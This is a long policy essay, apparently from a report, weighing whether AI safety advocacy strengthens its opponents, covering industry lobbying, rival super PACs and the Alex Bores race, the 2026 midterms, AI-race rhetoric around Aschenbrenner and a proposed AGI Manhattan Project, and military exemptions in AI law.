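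## Does lobbying strengthen the opponents of regulation?

The AI companies' push for preemption is partly a reaction to state laws that safety advocates wanted. Some people who share the advocates' fears worry that each campaign for a law leads the companies to fight harder. But an industry that is investing hundreds of billions of dollars would probably have hired lobbyists whatever the advocates did.

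### How to tell whether advocacy is to blame

Companies may organise in response to a campaign, which is known as counter-mobilisation. Republicans and Democrats may take opposite sides on AI safety, so that neither party can pass much without a landslide. Officials may stop listening if catastrophes don't follow the warnings. The movement's most extreme members may also put people off its moderate ones. Each of these can happen for reasons unrelated to advocacy:

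| Possible harm | What would implicate advocacy | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-mobilisation | Companies spend more after safety campaigns, and aim the money at the campaigners and their bills | More money at stake, or rules that other groups want |
| Polarisation | The parties move apart on safety after advocates take it up | The president's views, donors' loyalties, anger about data centres |
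| Lost credibility | Officials cite failed warnings when they reject new ones | Industry lobbying, or warnings too vague to act on |
| Extreme members | Support for moderate groups or safety laws falls after disruptive or violent acts | A general change in the public mood |

### The industry's response in 2023 and 2024

AI lobbying in Washington stayed at a similar level from 2019 to 2022. In 2023 the number of lobbyists more than doubled, from 1,552 to 3,410, according to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, which counts a person once for each client. Opponents of regulation may have been responding to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, published that March, but the timing fits commercial interest just as well, because ChatGPT had come out less than four months before the letter.

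Commercial interest is the more likely explanation for most of the increase, given who the clients were. Technology companies hired only a fifth of the lobbyists. The rest worked for banks, carmakers, hospitals, universities and other organizations, and a bank, for example, has little reason to fight a rule about models that might escape human control. The number lobbying the White House rose from 323 in the first quarter to 931 in the last, an increase Public Citizen links to President Biden's executive order on AI that October. The order led the government to demand safety test results from some developers, as advocates wanted, but it also directed health officials to work on AI in medicine.

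Some of the industry's lobbying responded directly to safety advocates. In 2024, IBM and Meta led a loosely coordinated campaign to convince lawmakers that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to human existence, and that strict safety rules would let China overtake America. Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch were also involved. The companies would have had little reason to rebut warnings of extinction if everyone in Congress had ignored them, so advocacy probably shaped what these companies said, and perhaps how much they spent.

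Other lobbying by AI companies would have happened even if safety advocates had not lobbied. In ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, Craig Albright, the top lobbyist for a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, said his team was "pushing on an open door", mostly explaining the technology to members of Congress who wanted to learn about it.

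### When the warnings don't come true

Two congressmen changed their minds, which looks like a sign that warnings about AI had lost credibility. Ted Lieu said in 2023 that the most advanced AI "freaked" him out, and he called for regulation. A year later he said being scared wasn't enough and he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. Jay Obernolte said in April 2024 that his colleagues had become more realistic and that the dangers of AI did not include an army of evil robots. He also opposed licensing for frontier models.

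In July 2026, Lieu and Obernolte both introduced bills to address catastrophic risk, Lieu the Kill Switch bill and Obernolte the FRONTIER Act. The early warnings regained any credibility they had lost once there were incidents to point to. Neither man had complained in 2024 that a prediction had failed. Lieu had objected that the warnings were vague, and the breach at Hugging Face resolved that objection by providing a concrete example.

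False alarms can do harm in other fields. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed more people in parts of the United States where more of the recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths, presumably because people took shelter less often after several false warnings.

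People can tell within an hour or so whether a tornado warning was right, and they may hear several a year. Most warnings about AI have no date, which makes them harder to disprove but also, as Lieu complained, harder to act on. Advocates who give dates run a bigger risk of appearing wrong. If no such event has happened by late 2027, Amodei's six-to-twelve-month warning about misaligned agents will be easy to quote as a false alarm, even though he said only that it could happen.

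### Super PACs on both sides

The industry moved into elections in August 2025 with Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started with about $100 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the largest donors.

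Leading the Future's founders copied their plan from the cryptocurrency industry. That industry's super PAC, Fairshake, and its affiliates spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional races, and Fairshake's candidates won 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Fairshake spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto. Its advertisements focused on issues voters cared about and didn't mention crypto, and Leading the Future's advertisements often don't mention AI. Andreessen and Horowitz are major donors to both groups, which also share a strategist.

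The crypto industry was rich and feared regulation, and it built a political fund even though no one was campaigning against crypto as a threat to humanity. The AI industry would probably have built one too without safety advocacy, though that advocacy may have affected when it did so and whom it attacked.

In this case the advocates were also responding to their opponents. Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules, launched some months after Leading the Future. Its co-founder Brad Carson told the Los Angeles Times that the attempt to repeat the crypto campaign "means that we have to engage", and called Leading the Future "the forcing function". Anthropic pledged $20 million to a related nonprofit in February 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the use of its money on elections, but Amodei also gave Public First $1 million himself.

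Business rivalry makes it harder to tell whether either side's campaigning provoked the other's. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, staff and investors. Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology companies' political spending, says in WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that the political fight mirrors this competition. Some of the money raised against Public First may therefore be intended to oppose Anthropic.

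### The campaign against Alex Bores

The clearest evidence that safety advocacy provokes the industry is Leading the Future's decision to target Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. Bores entered the primary for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan in October 2025, and Leading the Future began attacking him the next month. He was the only candidate it had opposed by the time of the vote, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

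The advertisements mostly concerned his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. Bores said he had left because of that work. His supporters ended up spending over twice as much as Leading the Future:

| Source of the money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | For Bores | Over $13 million |
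| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Employees of AI companies | Donations to his campaign | Over $450,000 |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher, his main opponent | At least $10 million |

Bores lost on 23 June 2026, with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%. The attacks seem to have made him better known. On Kalshi, a betting market, his chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. Lasher's rose from 61% to 68%, so Bores gained most of what the other candidates lost. He also gained in the polls, going from nine points behind in April to within four points in May. Shortly before the vote, WUWM judged that the many messages had mainly raised his profile.

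Nobody knows how Bores would have done without the attacks. They brought him national press coverage and much of the money his supporters spent, but the advertisements may still have cost him votes. He was always the underdog, since both Governor Hochul and the retiring congressman had endorsed Lasher.

Leading the Future gained little from the result. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he promised not to take his cues from either AI company. The industry's network then lost money and allies because its attack on an advocate had provoked a backlash. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million gift after OpenAI's employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would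 not give again.

The attack on Bores may still have worked as a threat to other politicians. White pointed out before the vote that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that super PACs want victories mainly to warn other candidates. Election results can't show how many politicians decided to keep quiet about AI because of what happened to Bores.

### A Republican bill in Utah

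Another sponsor of a frontier safety bill, Doug Fiefia, won his Republican primary for Utah's state senate on 23 June. He beat a sitting senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, Broadband Breakfast reports. Four months earlier, the White House had told the leader of Utah's senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, HB 286, and considered it "unfixable". The bill had passed a House committee with no votes against it, but then died in the senate.

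The White House's letter stopped a law, so opposition from the top of the party matters, but the letter is much weaker evidence that advocacy created that opposition. President Trump's executive order two months earlier targeted state AI laws in general, not just those on catastrophic risk. Fiefia's victory also suggests that a Republican can defy the president on AI and keep his voters, though a state primary depends on many things and AI may have been a minor one.

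### Punishing an imperfect bill

Advocates can also frighten politicians. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht criticises advocates' reaction to the Great American AI Act, the June draft that would have frozen some state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, the draft's Democratic co-author. Leicht writes that the advertisements left out the draft's safety measures and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One advertisement ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

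Leicht liked the draft but accepts that it would almost certainly have failed anyway. He worries more about the next politician, who may care deeply about safety and be willing to make difficult trades, but disagree with the advocates about privacy or the economy. After watching Trahan, that politician may decide to avoid the subject.

Leicht thinks the advocates made two bets. The first was that they would get better offers as AI became a bigger issue, so they wanted to defeat early deals quickly. The second was to rely on the very broad alliance that had fought the 2025 moratorium, including labour unions, child safety groups and populists, most of whom would never accept preemption in return for frontier safety rules. Leicht finds each bet reasonable but objects that a handful of organisations have committed the whole movement to them. He wants many separate groups that can speak to different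 kinds of politician. They would also be harder to attack, since an opponent can cancel out a single well-known group's spending by spending a fraction as much.

Trahan's next move is the best answer to him. In November she returned with an outline closer to what the advocates wanted, with a floor in place of the ceiling. That month, Lau and colleagues report, more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. One of its chairs is Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who introduced the Kill Switch bill with Lieu. The bet on time appears to have succeeded, and many politicians are still willing to be associated with the subject.

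This doesn't refute Leicht entirely. The Democrats' victory in the midterms may have moved Trahan more than the advertisements did, and she still lacked Obernolte's support. Suppose ten members of Congress might each sponsor a safety bill that has a 5% chance of passing and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. The chance that at least one passes is 40%, so if Congress passes no more than one, the expected cut is 0.8 points. If harsh advertisements scare off four of the ten, the chance falls to 26%, and each remaining bill would have to cut the risk by 3 points to make up the difference. Pressure that produces better bills can therefore be worth losing some sponsors, but advocates who see the improved bills don't see the ones that the lost sponsors would have introduced.

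### Extreme protest

Most research on how a movement's extreme members affect the rest of it is about causes other than AI. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its protesters blocked roads or vandalised property. In five of the six experiments, they also supported its cause less.

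Radical tactics may nevertheless help moderate groups in the same movement. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 Americans on animal rights and climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a group that used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. A British survey found something similar after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to increase their support for Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental charity.

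These results are compatible, since a road blockade can make its organisers unpopular while making a charity look sensible. If they carry over to AI, a call to ban superintelligence would do little to help or harm the groups that want audits, as long as the campaigners stay peaceful. But the comparison only helps moderates if people can tell the groups apart. Most people have heard of several environmental organisations, but probably few could name two that work on AI safety. Also, the experiments measured public opinion, while a safety bill depends at least as much on legislators and companies.

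Violence is a much greater danger to a movement. In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied black-led US protests in the 1960s and found that nonviolent ones increased the Democratic vote among white people living nearby. He estimates that violent ones moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the 1968 presidential election.

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after it learned of a threat, reportedly from a former member of the protest group Stop AI. Support for regulation grew over the following year, so the incident evidently did not discredit the cause of regulation. A murder could discredit it, especially if the killer quoted the warnings of respectable advocates.

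### Has AI safety become partisan?

The gap between Republicans and Democrats in concern about AI nearly closed as warnings multiplied after 2022. If advocacy had polarised the public, the gap should have widened. In 2021, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%. The question covers every kind of worry about AI, so the results don't rule out a split over catastrophic risk.

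Republican and Democratic politicians are also closer on AI than their speeches suggest. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1, an AI sceptic, to 5, an AI booster, based on their votes and public statements. The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The ratings come from a single year, so they don't show whether the parties are converging.

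Even the disagreement about data centres is mainly among politicians. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed having one built near them but still voted mostly for Republicans. In September, PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presented a poll on AI's environmental effects as a rare case of agreement. Concern about those effects had grown over the previous year.

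AI safety could still become a party issue. Trump has rejected both a slowdown and most state laws. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans. Leading Democrats now promise to investigate the technology companies. Advocates did not cause any of this, but they could make AI safety more partisan. Those who campaign for Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium on data centres are tying safety to the one AI question that clearly divides Congress by party.

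### The 2026 midterms

By the simplest count, the industry's network did better on 3 November than the safety advocates' network. NDTV Profit gives these results, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |

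But Leading the Future backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its allies' only large spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that twelve competitive races with crypto or AI money had a result by the next morning, and that the candidates those industries favoured had lost nine of them.

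The winning candidates backed by Public First include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI Act. The winners backed by Leading the Future are less reliable allies for it. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, wants federal guardrails and says AI "could also destroy our kids". Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who later supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

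In exit polls, two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI will do society more harm than good, and over half said data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Voters also sided against data centres in at least 39 of 41 local ballot measures. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that only 3% of respondents to an NBC poll before the election called data centres the country's most important issue. Voters' main complaint about data centres was the price of electricity, so these results are weak evidence of support for laws to prevent a loss of control over AI.

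AI was also only one of many reasons for the Republicans' defeat. A president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats had less to gain from the subject. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were AI boosters, but that means little without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters.

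These results make it hard to argue that safety advocacy has strengthened its opponents with voters. Alex Jacquez of the advocacy group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. But the industry may still have influence inside Congress. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and the Senate's 60-vote threshold lets the industry stop a bill with 41 senators on its side, even if it loses most of the close races.

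## Do warnings make governments want AI sooner?

Lobbying can backfire even when it persuades politicians. If AI could overpower humanity, it could also overpower a country's enemies, so leaders who believe the warning may conclude that their own country should build it quickly.

Warnings make governments want AI sooner only if officials learn about AI's power mainly from the people who warn about it, and then care more about the power than the danger. The second condition is easy to imagine. Suppose a leader thinks powerful AI would bring a benefit of 1 if it works and a harm of 90 if it escapes control, and that it has a 2% chance of escaping. The expected value of building it is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 90 = −0.82. After hearing a warning, the leader believes that the chance of escape is 5%, but also that AI would bring lasting military dominance, which raises the benefit to 10. Now the expected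 value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The leader thinks AI is more dangerous than before, but wants it more. The warning would have worked as intended only if it had also convinced the leader that the harm from an escape would be greater than 190.

### Companies founded out of fear

The earliest examples involve companies. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The exchange, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, led to the founding of OpenAI that December. Altman wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement". Emails published by OpenAI show that he also planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before releasing any technology that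 might endanger humanity.

Fear of a rival soon made OpenAI's founders compete harder. When they heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was about to make their recruits large counteroffers, Altman proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad if the lab won. Later, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

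Worry about AI helped create two of the leading AI companies. Google and Facebook were already spending heavily on AI, so it would have advanced without OpenAI, but probably with fewer competitors and perhaps more slowly. The founding of these companies is the best evidence that people who fear AI can speed it up. It is weaker evidence against lobbying, because Altman started a company after deciding that nobody could stop AI, while safety advocates are trying to show that it can be stopped.

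OpenAI's first approach to the government apparently failed. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

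### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner had more success. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI much smarter than people, and before that at a charity that funded AI governance research. In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay in which he argued that superintelligence was close and that the United States had to build it before China. Fortune (2025) reports that policymakers and national security officials passed it around, and that President Trump's daughter Ivanka praised it. Many safety researchers had argued for caution and regulation, and they felt betrayed because he had used their arguments to attract investors to his new hedge fund.

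When Scott Aaronson read Aschenbrenner's essay, he thought some general would see it and demand action. Aaronson, a computer scientist who overlapped with him at OpenAI, later worried that people who want to accelerate AI at all costs would use the essay, whatever Aschenbrenner believed.

Some of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting the state involved are about safety. In *IV. The Project*, he predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argues that private companies can't keep out Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command such a weapon, and that competing companies would race through the most dangerous period instead of using their lead to make AI safe. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation is changing every week.

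He thought officials would have become interested even without him, because he expected them to act once AI's abilities became frightening. His historical example supports this. The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb early and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The government formed a committee, which gave Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. But the full-scale project began only in December 1941, after more experiments had convinced most scientists and a British report had called the bomb inevitable.

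An AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner's essay mostly repackaged what people inside the AI companies already believed. Those ideas would probably have reached Washington anyway, though later and in a less persuasive form. Not everyone in national security accepted them. By August, Kannegieter (2024) was questioning the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's dates in *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on Lawfare, a site widely read by national security lawyers.

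### A commission asks for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give their supplies the highest national priority.

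Aschenbrenner may well have influenced the commission. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, but his essay brought the idea into the mainstream. The essay appeared four months before the commission finished its research.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, gave other reasons. He told Axios (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", and that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time. At a hearing covered by The Washington Times (2024), he said America would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China reached AGI first. When Axios asked about losing control of AGI, he agreed that there were risks, but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese.

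Kuiken had heard about the danger and still wanted the power, as the backfire argument predicts. But he could have reached the same view by watching the companies and China, even if nobody had ever warned him about extinction. American officials and companies had also been talking about an AI contest with China for years, as these events described by Transformer show:

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | China announces that it aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, which alarms American technology and defence circles |
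| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg tells the Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead |
| 2019 | Defense Secretary Mark Esper asks technology companies to work with the military on AI |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI recommends a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending |

None of this required anyone to believe in superintelligence. People worried about catastrophe did have more influence under President Biden. Transformer traces his 2022 restrictions on chip exports partly to Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, officials increasingly accepted that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and that whoever got there first would keep a lasting advantage. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research institutes that shaped this thinking, and a programme that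 placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

The Trump administration then kept trying to win the AI race but dropped much of the reasoning behind it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks defined winning as the world running on American technology. If warnings about AGI had been the main reason Washington wanted to win, officials who dismissed the warnings should have wanted to win less. The warnings probably affected how Washington competed more than how much it wanted to win. Biden's officials tried to keep chips from China, while several of Trump's wanted to sell American technology as widely as possible.

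### What became of the safety institutes and summits

Warnings also persuaded governments to do what the advocates wanted. In November 2023 Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that recognised AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models. Commercial progress would have interested governments in AI anyway, but without the warnings they would have had little reason to set up offices to test whether people could lose control of it.

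The summits continued but moved away from safety. The 2025 meeting in Paris was called the AI Action Summit, and the 2026 meeting in Delhi was called the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain did not sign the final declaration there.

The British and American AI safety institutes outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day in office. The head of the American institute left a few weeks later, as the government began dismissing recently hired staff, who included most of its AI specialists, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names, becoming Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation,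 but they were still working in 2026, when they tested Kimi K3 together. Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but they give governments their own evidence of what AI can do, which lawmakers could use in a later law.

Governments also hear from people who want them to worry less about AI. In September 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang warned G20 commerce and technology ministers against messages driven by fear. He told them the worst outcome would be to fail to take advantage of AI and be "left behind", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). If safety advocates said nothing about AI's power, ministers would still hear about it from Huang, but they wouldn't hear about the danger from him.

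That is one reason some people who fear AI want officials to understand it better. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* says that in 2025 only a handful of people in the US government knew what was happening, and warns that unless this changes, the leaders of AI companies will decide the future.

### How talk of a race can start one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an AI race from the risks of talking about one. They considered how a race and talk of one could both encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would promote cooperation instead.

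Talk of an AI race can start one, even if everyone is sincere. One government hears that its rival is racing, so it spends more and keeps its research secret. The rival notices the money and the secrecy, takes them as proof of hostile intentions and does the same. The first government now has real evidence that its rival is racing, which was only a rumour before. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles had a similar effect on the United States.

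Ó hÉigeartaigh has since concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Transformer, drawing on later research he took part in, describes how companies used this story. A website paid for by Andreessen Horowitz claimed that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules.

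Most of this talk therefore came from opponents of safety laws and companies seeking contracts. But Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, who both take catastrophic risk seriously, spread it too. Officials who would discount a company asking for looser copyright rules may have found them more persuasive.

There is less evidence that the talk has changed what China does. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that Trump's AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. They also point out that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips. The danger of a self-fulfilling race is plausible, but so far only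 a few anecdotes support it, and nobody has identified a Chinese programme that exists because of American rhetoric.

Like Katzke and Futerman, Rendall and colleagues warn that a race could lead to war as well as loss of control. Safety advocates could add to the danger of war by convincing officials that superintelligence is real. Officials who consider it science fiction are unlikely to attack another country to prevent it, but those who have been convinced might consider an attack if intelligence agencies then reported that a rival was close to building it. However, officials who don't believe in superintelligence are also unlikely to guard against losing control of it.

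Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to race ahead and then spend part of the lead on safety. The plan depends on China not attacking first and on an American government in the lead caring about safety. They would prefer countries to share what they learn about controlling AI, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing makes sense because no government gains when a rival loses control of its AI.

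Advocates can therefore reduce the risk of backfire by choosing carefully what they emphasise. Telling leaders that superintelligence would make its owner supreme gives them a reason to build it. They have much less reason if they hear that nobody knows how to control it and that it would be as dangerous to its owner as to everyone else. But Kuiken heard both claims, and advocates can't choose which one a leader remembers.

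### Rules for companies, exceptions for the state

Even a government that listens to the warnings may restrict other people's AI work but not its own. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that governments have little incentive to care about long-term global risks and strong incentives to develop AI for their own purposes. He expects regulation to slow useful applications while governments keep the military and surveillance uses. The public would then lose benefits such as better medicine, and the most dangerous work would continue.

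Some laws do make this exception, such as the European Union's AI Act, which doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Such an exemption could also make AI development more secret, if a company that can't legally train a model for customers trains it for the defence ministry instead. Aschenbrenner's chapter describes what might follow. Researchers would work in a secure facility under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave, and the government would keep military uses of superintelligence for itself. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn about a near-disaster there than they did about the breach at Hugging Face.

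The main reply is that states were pursuing military AI long before anyone regulated AI companies, so military use can evidently grow without civilian rules driving it. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Congress passed no law restricting frontier models. Trump's 2025 plan both removes regulations and speeds up military purchases of AI.

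Tabarrok could answer that regulation still wouldn't reach this work. But a law that controls just part of the danger backfires only if it also slows applications that would have made people safer from AI, such as better defences against hacking.

Exempting secret government projects from an AI law backfires if it adds more danger from those projects than the law prevents elsewhere. Suppose companies' ordinary projects contribute 16 percentage points of risk and secret government projects contribute 4. A law that cuts the risk from ordinary projects by a quarter removes 4 points, so the exemption would have to double the danger from secret projects to cancel the benefit. That seems unlikely while companies develop nearly all frontier models for ordinary customers. A modest audit requirement would give them little reason to move to secret government work, though a ban on civilian training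 with a military exemption would give them a very strong reason to do so.

Secrecy can also make AI safer. The measures that hide a project from the public make it harder for spies to steal a model, and a single government project might be easier to pause for a few months than the work of several competing companies. But officials who expect the project to help them win a war may be even less willing to pause than companies would be, and a leader who controls it could use it against political opponents at home. Advocates who can't remove a national security exemption could at least ask for independent inspectors with security clearances to run the same tests inside classified projects.

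## What happens if safety advocates stay out of politics?

Deciding not to lobby for fear that it will backfire has its own risks. Companies would still press for the laws they want. Legislators would still write laws about AI, but without hearing from the people most worried about catastrophe.

In the earlier example, the expected risk was 20.3% with a campaign and 20% without it. Suppose that if advocates stay silent, there is a one in four chance that companies win a law that blocks stronger laws and raises the risk to 22%, and that the campaign would have stopped that law. The expected risk without the campaign is then 20.5% rather than 20%, so the campaign is worth running.

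The ten-year freeze on state AI laws that failed in 2025 would have been a law of this kind. But the alliance against it was so broad that it would probably have defeated the freeze even if safety advocates had stayed silent.

Staying out of politics probably does more harm when few other groups want a law. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, but the FRONTIER Act's sponsors list only three state laws on catastrophic risk that their bill would displace. This suggests that legislators, left to themselves, mostly write laws about harms voters have already noticed.

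### Policies without champions

Jason Green-Lowe's *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 series of posts, makes a detailed case for lobbying. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a group of about ten people who lobbied Congress for strict safety laws. He argues that good safety techniques spread without much help because developers want models that follow instructions, but that somebody has to fight for good policies because they cost powerful companies money and those companies oppose them.

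Politicians also have little time. Green-Lowe imagines a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas, each with 20 topics and 25 proposals per topic. That leaves one hour a year for each proposal, and interruptions take up half of it. The staffer is unlikely to spend the remaining half hour on a policy paper on a website unless someone visits to explain it.

Yet by his count, the United States had about 203 full-time researchers on AI governance and only 56 advocates. He says this has left many policies "orphaned", with no one in politics to champion them.

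Green-Lowe had an interest in this conclusion because his group was running out of money and the series began with an appeal for funds. He made the count himself from websites and LinkedIn profiles, and did not publish the list. The count also predates Public First and its election spending, so the shortage of advocates is probably less severe now.

A bigger weakness in his argument is that powerful advocacy for a harmful policy makes things worse. He treats the value of the movement's work as the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy, and a harmful policy has negative quality. He replies that the best policies are clearly beneficial. They would require a developer to check with someone else, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. He estimates that this would cost the industry about $1 billion a year, under 1% of its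 revenue. That is a good answer for audits, but it doesn't settle whether a pause would help.

Green-Lowe disagrees with people who would rather wait until advocates are more skilled or the moment is better. He thinks waiting gains nothing, because companies will oppose a safety bill whenever it appears. He is probably right that delay wouldn't have kept the companies out of politics. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, most of whom would have had jobs without any safety advocacy. But he goes too far when he says that advocates don't change the total amount of opposition, since the industry's super PAC singled out Alex Bores. Delay also uses up time. He estimated that even a very popular bill introduced in May 2025 would not produce working rules until about October 2027.

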